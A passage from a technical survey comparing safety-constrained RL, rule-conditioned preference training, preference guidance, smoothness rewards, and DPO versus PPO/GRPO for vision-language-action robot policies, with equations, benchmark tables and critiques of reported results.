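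SafeVLA, a method from 2025, addresses the weighting problem by separating safety from the task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes its formulation as a constrained Markov decision process. The policy maximizes its expected task reward while the expected total of each of $m$ safety costs stays within a budget $d_j$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big]\le d_j,\qquad j=1,\dots,m$$

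Here $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $c_{j,t}$ is a safety cost and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is reinforcement learning on numerical rewards and costs, so it needs no preference pairs.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract each cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda_j$, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while that cost exceeds its limit and falls while the cost is below it. The developer chooses an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the weight, whereas in GRAPE the developer guesses the weight and sees what collision rate results. SafeVLA also deliberately elicits unsafe behaviour during development, which makes rare hazards more likely to appear in the training data.

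However, the budget limits only the average safety cost per attempt. If each collision adds 1 to an attempt's safety cost and the budget is 0.1, then, ignoring the discount, a policy can meet the budget by colliding once in every ten attempts or ten times in one attempt out of a hundred. Training may also fail to meet the budget. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that Lagrangian methods often leave violations or make the policy overly cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximizes the task reward where the robot can, and teaches recovery near the boundary beyond which it can't. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports a 57% lower cumulative safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher.

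Another difficulty with learning from safety costs is that the policy may have to cause accidents first. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this exploration into a video world model that predicts an action's future safety costs. Collisions in the model do no physical damage, although its predictions can be wrong.

None of these training methods blocks an unsafe action on the running robot. *VLSA* (2025) makes this objection to SafeVLA and adds a safety layer that needs no further training. The layer uses control barrier functions, which are positive while the robot is in a safe region, for instance while the gripper is far enough from an obstacle. A filter of this kind checks each planned action before the robot moves. If the action would bring the function too close to zero, the filter replaces it with a nearby action that doesn't. It can enforce a limit at every step, but only for hazards it can locate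 and only if its model of the robot's motion is accurate. A developer can combine it with preference training, which would reduce how often the filter has to intervene.

### Giving the policy the rule as an input

GRAPE and SafeVLA train a fixed definition of safety into the weights, so the developer has to retrain the model if the required clearance changes from 10 cm to 20 cm. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a drone version of π0.5 that takes the rule as input, along with the camera images and the instruction.

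The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that adds time limits to words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can use such a rule to compute by how much a recorded flight obeyed or broke it, a score called robustness. For the rule "always stay at least 1 metre from the table", robustness is the flight's smallest distance from the table, in metres, minus 1. A flight whose closest approach is 1.3 metres scores 0.3, and one whose closest approach is 0.8 metres scores −0.2. A network encodes the rule's structure and passes the result to the VLA as additional tokens.

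The preference pairs come from checking the same recorded flights against many rules. A flight that stays low may satisfy one rule and violate another, so it can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. Wang and colleagues started with 3,000 simulated flights in ten warehouses and checked them against randomly generated rules. After filtering, they had 13,494 preference pairs for 1,224 distinct rules, with no human labels. Both flights in a pair have the same instruction, rule and warehouse, and start from nearby positions.

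Training first imitates flights that satisfy their rules, then applies a preference loss. Let $\bar\ell_\theta^{+}$ and $\bar\ell_\theta^{-}$ be the flow-matching errors on the satisfying and the violating flight, averaged over several moments, and let "ref" mark the same errors under the policy from the imitation stage. The margin and the loss are

$$\Delta=\beta\big[(\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}^{+}-\bar\ell_\theta^{+})-(\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}^{-}-\bar\ell_\theta^{-})\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}=H(\Delta-c)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\bar\ell_\theta^{+}-\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}^{+}\big)$$

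$H$ is the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small deviations and linearly for large ones. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while this loss is lowest when the margin equals a fixed target $c$, an idea from identity preference optimization (IPO). The second term applies only when the policy has become worse at reconstructing the satisfying flight. It guards against the policy getting worse at both behaviours while the preference loss still falls.

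One weakness is that the loss evaluates both flights' actions using camera images from the flight that satisfied the rule. At the same moment in the other flight, the drone may have been somewhere else, so its actions can look wrong for reasons unrelated to the rule.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of flights that obeyed the rule, followed by the percentage that completed the instruction. "New numbers" means familiar kinds of rule with new limits and deadlines, and "new structures" means operator combinations absent from training.

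| Method | Rules from training | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without the rule | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Imitation of satisfying flights | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation and robustness reward | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| The same with doubled reward weight | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

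The two methods in the middle rows directly maximize a smooth version of the robustness score. They obey the rule more often than imitation alone but complete the task less often, probably because the score keeps rising as the drone moves further from the limit. A drone that has to stay below 3 metres gets a higher score for flying at ground level, even though flying that low has no practical benefit. The preference loss mostly avoids this problem, improving on its own imitation stage by 15 to 20 percentage points without lowering task success. Wang and colleagues didn't continue the imitation stage for the same additional time, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

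When the rule was written into the text instruction instead of using the special encoder, compliance was 66.5% for rules from training and 70.1% for new numbers. A VLA can therefore use a written rule, though less reliably than with the encoder.

Logic-VLA still broke the rule in 18% to 25% of flights. Its worst flight under the training rules had a robustness of −1.62, compared with −9.11 without the rule, so the violations became smaller as well as rarer. The separate rates for following the rule and completing the task don't show how many flights did both, but for the training rules it must be at least 71%. The rules were limits on the drone's own coordinates, which are easier to check than its distance to a moving person. All flights took place in a simulator that moved the drone to the positions the policy requested, so the tests don't include wind or the delays of a real aircraft. As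 with GRAPE, nothing stops the drone when it is about to break the rule.

### The same task in half the time

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used preferences for speed and movement shape. The goal was behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces, which is difficult for methods that select among the policy's existing behaviours.

In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the user picks the ones they like best, usually the top 40% of the successes. The method then trains one network to work in two modes. In the general mode it imitates all successful attempts collected so far, and in the preferred mode, which a special word in the instruction switches on, it imitates only recently selected ones. To generate an action, the program computes the velocity field in both modes and exaggerates the difference:

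$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{pref}}-v_{\text{all}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. With $w=1$ the robot imitates the preferred attempts, and with $w=5$, the setting for π0.5, it exaggerates what distinguishes them from attempts overall. In the idealized theory, guidance divides a behaviour's frequency among preferred attempts by its frequency among all attempts, raises that ratio to the power $w$, and multiplies the behaviour's probability by the result, before rescaling so that probabilities sum to 1. If high arcs make up 10% of all attempts and 25% of the preferred ones, guidance with $w=5$ raises their share to about 96%. The next batch then contains even higher arcs to choose from. Unlike DPO, the method has no loss term that lowers the probability of a rejected attempt.

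For the speed objective, the preferred attempts are those that finish sooner. For the detour objective, they are those that move higher or further to one side. Rho and colleagues tested both on a real arm that had to place a red cube on a plate. After five rounds of 30 labelled attempts each, the average time had fallen from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. For the detour, 150 attempts over three rounds raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. For a third objective, throwing the cube, the distance increased about 4.5 times.

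Success on the real arm stayed above 90% in most rounds. With 30 attempts in a round, a measured 90% is consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 97%, so a moderate loss of reliability could go unnoticed. Rho and colleagues measured only speed and success, so an arm that handled the cube more roughly would have scored no worse.

The drop in success was clearer in simulation. On three LIBERO tasks, π0.5 became 25% to 38% faster over ten rounds. Across the speed and detour tests, success mostly stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Later rounds lowered success by 20% to 30%. Success fell to about 30% in one RoboMimic task, where a small diffusion policy had to take a longer path to a cube.

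Rho and colleagues suspected that the last policy had too little variety to build on, since the length of its detours varied by only about 1%. To test this, they trained two versions of π0.5 on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm, one with heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other with heights from 14 to 16 cm. After preference training, the policy with more varied demonstrations reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success. The other reached about 20 cm, and its success fell to roughly 50%. Varied demonstrations can therefore help later preference training, even though they cause trouble for plain imitation.

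The PrefPI paper also compares the method with DPO on RoboMimic, giving both the same number of labels and fresh attempts in every round. DPO changed the behaviour in the desired direction, but by less than PrefPI did. When the preference was for success over failure, imitating the successful attempts worked about as well as PrefPI, and slightly better on two of three tasks. Guidance is mainly useful when the desired behaviour is rare. Since a clock can rank attempts by speed, these results don't show how well PrefPI handles a preference that a person can't measure.

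### Smoothness as a reward

Jerky motion wears out joints and makes precise placement harder. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success made OpenVLA's movements rougher. On LIBERO, average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 0.374 after SFT and 0.402 after reinforcement learning.

SmoothVLA is mainly a reward method, although the paper also describes it as comparing trajectories. Each attempt $\zeta$ earns

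$$R(\zeta)=I(\zeta)\,\big(1-0.2\,\bar J(\zeta)\big)$$

where $I$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\bar J$ is the average jerk. Training uses GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same instruction, subtracts their average reward from each one's and divides by the standard deviation. At an average jerk of 0.40 the reward for a success is 0.92, and at 0.35 it is 0.93. This difference hardly matters when some attempts in the group fail. But if all of them succeed, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies it, and smoothness decides which attempts training reinforces. A failure earns zero however violent it was, so the reward gives the policy no reason to fail gently.

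Li and colleagues report 13.8% less jerk than with standard reinforcement learning and 4.5% less than with SFT. Applying these percentages to the averages above gives slightly different values, 0.347 and 0.357, both below the SFT average.

They also trained a version of DPO that accounts for smoothness. The table shows success rates in percent. The second column averages over reworded instructions and changes to lighting, background and layout from LIBERO-Plus.

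| Training | Standard scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.1 | 22.0 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 39.2 |
| DPO with smoothness | 85.2 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 84.5 | 39.2 |
| GRPO with smoothness | 85.6 | 46.2 |

Training for smoothness barely improved success in the standard scenes but raised it by 5.6 points with DPO and 7 points with GRPO in the altered ones. Most of the DPO gain came from scenes with new backgrounds, where success rose from 42.1% to 58.6%. Adding random noise to the GRPO reward instead of the jerk term slightly lowered success, so the improvement depends on what the extra term measures. Li and colleagues don't explain how they built the DPO pairs, which makes the DPO result hard to interpret or repeat. They tested only in simulation, where rough motion can't overheat a motor or loosen a joint.

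## How does preference optimization differ from reinforcement learning on task rewards?

In Li and colleagues' tests of smooth motion, DPO and GRPO raised OpenVLA's success by almost the same amount, although DPO learned from comparisons and GRPO from numerical rewards. When Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA with both kinds of method, reinforcement learning outperformed preference optimization by up to 73 percentage points. The two updates are too similar mathematically to explain a gap that large. Most of the gap probably comes from how much data each method had and which policy produced that data.

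### Two ways to weight an action

The simplest form of task-reward reinforcement learning is the policy gradient. The current policy attempts the task, and training then adjusts the probability of each action it took:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward per attempt. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually earns from that situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

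TPO sums the same log-probability gradients but weights them by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ in the preferred attempt and by $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ in the rejected one, where $m$ is the scaled margin. Wu and colleagues derive the equivalent for flow-matching policies, where the weight multiplies the gradient of the flow-matching error. A preferred action chunk then gets an ordinary imitation update, and a rejected one gets the reverse.

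Suppose the policy gets the eggplant into the pot in 20% of attempts, and the advantage is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the average outcome. Actions in a successful attempt then have a weight of 0.8, and actions in a failed one have a weight of −0.2. Once the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so training concentrates on the remaining failures. If every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

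With $\beta=0.1$, TPO's weights on the preferred and rejected trajectories start at 0.05 and −0.05, regardless of the robot's success rate. They fall to about a tenth of those values when the margin reaches 3, which can happen while the robot still drops the eggplant. Unlike the policy gradient, which fades when the robot's results stop varying, DPO's gradient fades when the policy confidently ranks the stored recordings.

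### What a success flag tells each method

When a program builds preference pairs by checking which attempts succeeded, the pairs contain no more information about the goal than the success flags, because the flags determine every pair. For example, five attempts with one success yield four pairs, but these contain only five yes-or-no answers. The pairs also leave out ties, where both attempts succeed or both fail. If the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, two random attempts have different outcomes only 18% of the time.

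Comparisons can add information when they come from a source other than the task reward, such as a person who prefers the gentler of two successful attempts. Numerical rewards can include such criteria too, but someone must first write them as a formula.

Building preference pairs from a success flag also weakens the pull toward the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who values success at 1 and failure at 0 prefers the success 73% of the time. With a success flag, the success is preferred every time, which corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by widening the margin until training ends, whatever the value of $\beta$. Reinforcement learning with the same KL penalty has a finite optimum because the reward for success stays at 1. However, many reinforcement learning methods leave out that penalty, and in *RL's Razor* the robot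 policy kept most of its old skill without one.

The methods also differ in how recent their data must be. The policy gradient is correct only for attempts by the current policy, so training needs new attempts after every few updates, while DPO can keep reusing stored pairs. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) object in *TGRPO* that GRAPE's policy drifts away from the one that made its training attempts. They also claim that their method trains two to three times as efficiently as GRAPE, although they compare its success rates only with those of SFT and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm described below.

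A policy explores by making new attempts. If it finds a better grasp in one attempt out of 200, five attempts have a 2.5% chance of including that grasp, while 1,000 attempts are almost certain to include it. Reinforcement learning makes the grasp a little more common in the next batch, and it can eventually become the usual one. Preference training can do the same if developers collect new pairs often enough, but GRAPE's three rounds of five attempts per task give the policy few chances to find such a grasp.

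Reward-based training can also work entirely from stored data. *OGPO* splits recordings into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes. It rewards progress through segments that reached their subgoal and gives a penalty at the end of those that did not. A network learns to predict the total future reward from each situation, and these predictions are used to compute the advantage $A_t$ of each action. The policy then imitates every recorded action with the weight $e^{A_t/\beta}$, up to a maximum. With $\beta=1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −1 counts 0.37 times as much. Unlike DPO and the policy gradient, this training never pushes the policy away from a mistake, because no weight is negative.

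### PPO and the learned value function

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can go. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

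where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good action brings no further benefit once it has become 20% more likely. The updated policy then makes new attempts, and the limit starts again from there. After ten such rounds, the action could be six times as likely as at the start. DPO's penalty normally applies to the total change instead.

PPO estimates advantages with a value function, a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will still earn from a given situation. Suppose this network predicts a 30% chance of success while the gripper approaches the eggplant and 70% after a firm grasp. In the simplest version of the calculation, the grasp has an advantage of 0.4. If the arm later drops the eggplant, the prediction falls to zero and the actions around the drop have an advantage of −0.7, but the grasp's advantage stays positive. TPO would make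 both the grasp and the drop less likely. The benefit depends on accurate predictions, which a new value function can't make until it has been trained on the task.

Xu and colleagues list VLA-RL (2025) among the methods that apply PPO to VLAs, and they use RL4VLA (2025) as the PPO baseline in their own tests. With RL4VLA, OpenVLA reached 92.5% success in SimplerEnv, compared with 41.7% after SFT, and 70.5% in ManiSkill3, compared with 15.0% after SFT.

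They improved on this baseline by adding rewards within each stage of a task. These rewards use a potential $\Phi$, which for reaching is $\sigma(1-d/d_0)$, where $d$ is the distance from gripper to object and $d_0$ sets the scale. At each step, the policy receives

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

If the gripper moves from distance $d_0$ to $d_0/2$, the potential rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and the robot gets a reward of about 0.12. If it moves back, it loses the same amount (ignoring the discount $\gamma$), so it can't collect rewards by hovering near the eggplant. The stage rewards helped most on precise tasks. In ManiSkill3, OpenVLA's success rate at standing a peg upright rose from 32.0% to 89.7%.

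### Why scoring a group resembles comparing pairs

GRPO, which SmoothVLA also uses, does without a value function. Every action in attempt $i$ has the advantage $(R_i-\bar R)/s$, where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of $G$ attempts. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, one can rewrite the update as a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}\,g_i=\frac{1}{G\,s}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

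When rewards are only 1 or 0, pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing, and each pair of a success and a failure contributes the gradient of the success minus that of the failure. TPO uses the same difference and gives all its pairs equal weight at the start of training. If it used every success–failure pair in the group and treated length as GRPO does, its first update would therefore point in the same direction as GRPO's.

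TPO reduces the weight of pairs it already ranks well, while GRPO discards its attempts after a few updates and makes new ones. GRPO can also use the size of a reward difference, which DPO does not use. Neither method learns from the success flag when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails.

Chen and colleagues adapted GRPO to robots in June 2025. Their method, TGRPO, runs identical copies of a simulated task in parallel and stops them all as soon as one finishes. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reward functions that score the stages of the task. The advantage combines a comparison of the copies' rewards at each step with a comparison of their total rewards. The second comparison is necessary because two robots in the same stage get the same score for a step, even if only one of them goes on to succeed.

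On LIBERO's ten Object tasks, OpenVLA averaged 91.0% with TGRPO, 86.6% with PPO and 86.4% with SFT. The comparison is biased towards TGRPO, because Chen and colleagues tuned the weights of its total and step rewards separately for each task, trained several times and reported the best result. With 50 test attempts per task, picking the best of three equally good policies would add nearly 4 points on average. PPO's gradients also exploded at higher learning rates, so Chen and colleagues used rates at least ten times lower than TGRPO's, which may explain why PPO barely changed the policy. TGRPO averaged 86.8% with only the total rewards, which is close to ordinary GRPO, and 73.6% with only the step rewards.

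*PAPO-VLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later method, gives extra weight to decisive actions, such as the arm's switch from approaching to grasping. It searches successful attempts for large changes between consecutive actions. It then estimates how much the expected reward would drop if a slightly altered action replaced the original, and adds a multiple of this estimate to the GRPO advantage. With a plain success reward, the search gives every action in a failed attempt a score of zero, so decisive mistakes get no extra weight.

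Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 96% on LIBERO, compared with 81% for TGRPO and 80% for GRAPE. But a better starting policy could explain much of the lead, because OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, reaches 91% in the same table through imitation alone. Their test without the importance weights doesn't settle this, because its results match those of plain OpenVLA to two decimal places in all four task groups. Either GRPO without the weights brought no improvement, or the results in that row come from a policy that was never trained with reinforcement learning.

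GRPO did worse than DPO in Liu's tests, but Liu tested GRPO only on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and with limited compute. GRPO raised OpenVLA's success rate by 2 percentage points over SFT, which is one extra success if Liu used the usual 50 attempts. DPO gained 6 points with one random seed for the simulator, but only 2.7 points over three seeds. Liu concedes that the reward function needed more work and that the GRPO result is weaker evidence than the DPO results. The difference between the two methods is too small to rank them.

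### Policy gradients through the denoising steps

PPO and GRPO, like DPO, need action probabilities, which are hard to compute for diffusion policies. DPPO, a 2024 method, treats each denoising step as an action because the probability of a single step is easy to compute. Training then makes the steps that produced a good movement more likely.

DPPO can record every intermediate version of an action because the policy generates the action itself. A human correction comes with no such record, so Diffusion-DPO has to approximate the intermediate versions.

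A flow-matching policy is deterministic after its first noise sample, so its intermediate steps have no probabilities to adjust. Developers can create these probabilities by adding a little noise at every step. When Xu and colleagues tested π_RL, a 2025 method for reinforcement learning on flow-based VLAs, with π0.5, average success rose from 57.1% to 79.6% in SimplerEnv and from 25.6% to 80.1% in ManiSkill3. But on the SimplerEnv task of putting an eggplant in a basket, success fell from 69.7% to 55.0%, a drop of almost four standard errors if each policy made 300 attempts at the task.

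### Telling the policy which actions were good

π*0.6, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, uses rewards without computing any action probabilities. As Wu and colleagues describe the method, a value function first estimates the advantage of each recorded action. Actions above a threshold get the label "improvement" ($I=1$), and the others get the opposite label. The policy receives the label as an extra input and learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad. When the robot runs, the program always sets the label to "improvement". It can also exaggerate the difference the label makes, using the same guidance technique as Rho and colleagues' PrefPI.

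Bayes' rule shows what the policy learns from this:

$$\pi(a\mid o,\,I{=}1)=\pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(I{=}1\mid a,o)}{P(I{=}1\mid o)}$$

Suppose the gripper closes too early in 25% of the recordings, and the "improvement" label is on 10% of those early closings and 50% of the well-timed ones. When given that label, the trained policy closes the gripper early about 6% of the time. As in the theory behind DPO, training reweights existing behaviour, but here the loss is ordinary imitation, so it can't make both good and bad actions less likely.

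Wu and colleagues built their own version of π*0.6 as a baseline for FlowPRO. FlowPRO had the higher success rate on all four tasks with both base policies, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Its average was 96.0%, against 91.5% for the baseline, a gap of nearly four standard errors with 100 attempts per task and base policy. FlowPRO was also faster, averaging 27 seconds per attempt instead of 31. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single label is a weak signal that the rest of the model's input can drown out, while their loss acts directly on the generated movements.

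Wu and colleagues tested a modified version of the original method. They left out the value function and the advantage estimates, and labeled all human corrections and demonstrations as good and all rejected recordings as bad. Every good example therefore came from a person and every bad one from the policy, so the label also indicated who was in control. A value function could have marked some of the policy's own actions as improvements. They also used π0 and π0.5 as base policies instead of π0.6. The experiment compares two ways of using human labels, and does not show how FlowPRO would perform against reinforcement learning on rewards.

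### Preference training, PPO and the two in sequence

Xu and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison. They trained the same base models with their stage-aware preference loss (STA-TPO), with PPO using the stage rewards described above (STA-PPO), and with STA-TPO followed by STA-PPO. They call the full sequence of imitation, preference and interaction IPI. The table shows the average success rate (%) over four tasks.

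| Policy and simulator | SFT | STA-TPO | Reinforcement learning baseline | STA-PPO | IPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 51.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6 | 27.7 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 89.9 |

Preference training improved on SFT by 2 to 10 percentage points, while STA-PPO improved on it by 27 to 78. But preference training used only 50 stored pairs per task, and in SimplerEnv those pairs came from another policy. PPO made new attempts in the simulator throughout training and received rewards based on the objects' exact positions. A fair comparison of the losses would give DPO new pairs from the current policy and as many attempts as PPO. The table still shows what a developer gains from reinforcement learning in a simulator when only a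 few dozen pairs are available.

Adding the preference stage before PPO raised success by another 3 to 7 points. The largest gain, for π0.5 in SimplerEnv, came mostly from the eggplant task, where success rose from 63.7% with STA-PPO alone to 78.7% with both. Preference training alone had not improved success on that task, which was 69.7% before it and 68.7% after. It may have made useful movements common enough for PPO to build on, or the two PPO runs may have differed by chance. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a longer imitation stage before PPO would give a similar head start.

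### What each approach requires

The table summarizes the practical differences. Its last column covers advantage conditioning, as in π*0.6, and the weighted imitation in *OGPO*, when either is used to learn from stored data.

| Requirement | Pairs from human corrections | Pairs from a success flag | PPO or GRPO | Advantage conditioning or weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator or resets | The operator restores the scene for each pair | One reset per attempt, ideally to the same start | A reset for every new attempt, so usually a simulator | None |
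| Success detector | Not needed | Needed | Needed, or another reward function | Needed, unless people or a model label the data |
| Human time | High: 90 to 161 corrections per task in FlowPRO | Low if detection and resets are automatic | Low in simulation, high on a real robot | Depends on who labels the data |
| New rollouts | Enough to reveal failures | 75 to 80 per round in GRAPE | Many: 500 per iteration in *RL's Razor* | None |
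| Compute | Two policies evaluated on two behaviours | Two policies evaluated on two behaviours | Continual rollouts, plus a value function for PPO | Similar to imitation, usually plus a value function |
| New behaviour | The operator can demonstrate it | Limited to what the attempts contain | Can turn rare successes into habits | Mostly limited to the stored data |

The number of rollouts is the main obstacle to reinforcement learning on real robots. If an attempt and its reset take one minute, 500 attempts take more than eight hours, and reinforcement learning usually needs many iterations. FlowPRO also needed an operator, but a single correction shows the policy a movement it might not have found in hundreds of attempts.

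Reinforcement learning is the better choice when a developer has a good simulator, a program can reliably recognize success, and the policy already succeeds occasionally. If the policy never succeeds, neither reinforcement learning nor preference optimization can learn from the success flag. Rewards for partial progress can help, but they require a formula that the policy can't exploit. A robot that earns points for moving its gripper close to an eggplant may learn to stay there. For setting a limit on collisions, constrained reinforcement learning such as SafeVLA is more direct than success rewards or comparisons.

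Preferences are more useful than task rewards when each attempt is expensive or when people can recognize good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. They also still work once the policy usually succeeds, when nearly all attempts earn the same success reward.

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning on task rewards can complement each other. Xu and colleagues use preferences to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. A developer could also reverse the order, first using rewards in a simulator to make the policy reliable, then collecting a few dozen corrections on the real robot for contact forces and materials that the simulator gets wrong. The operator would only have to correct failures that remain after training in simulation, but the preference stage would need its own safeguard against undoing what the robot had learned in simulation.
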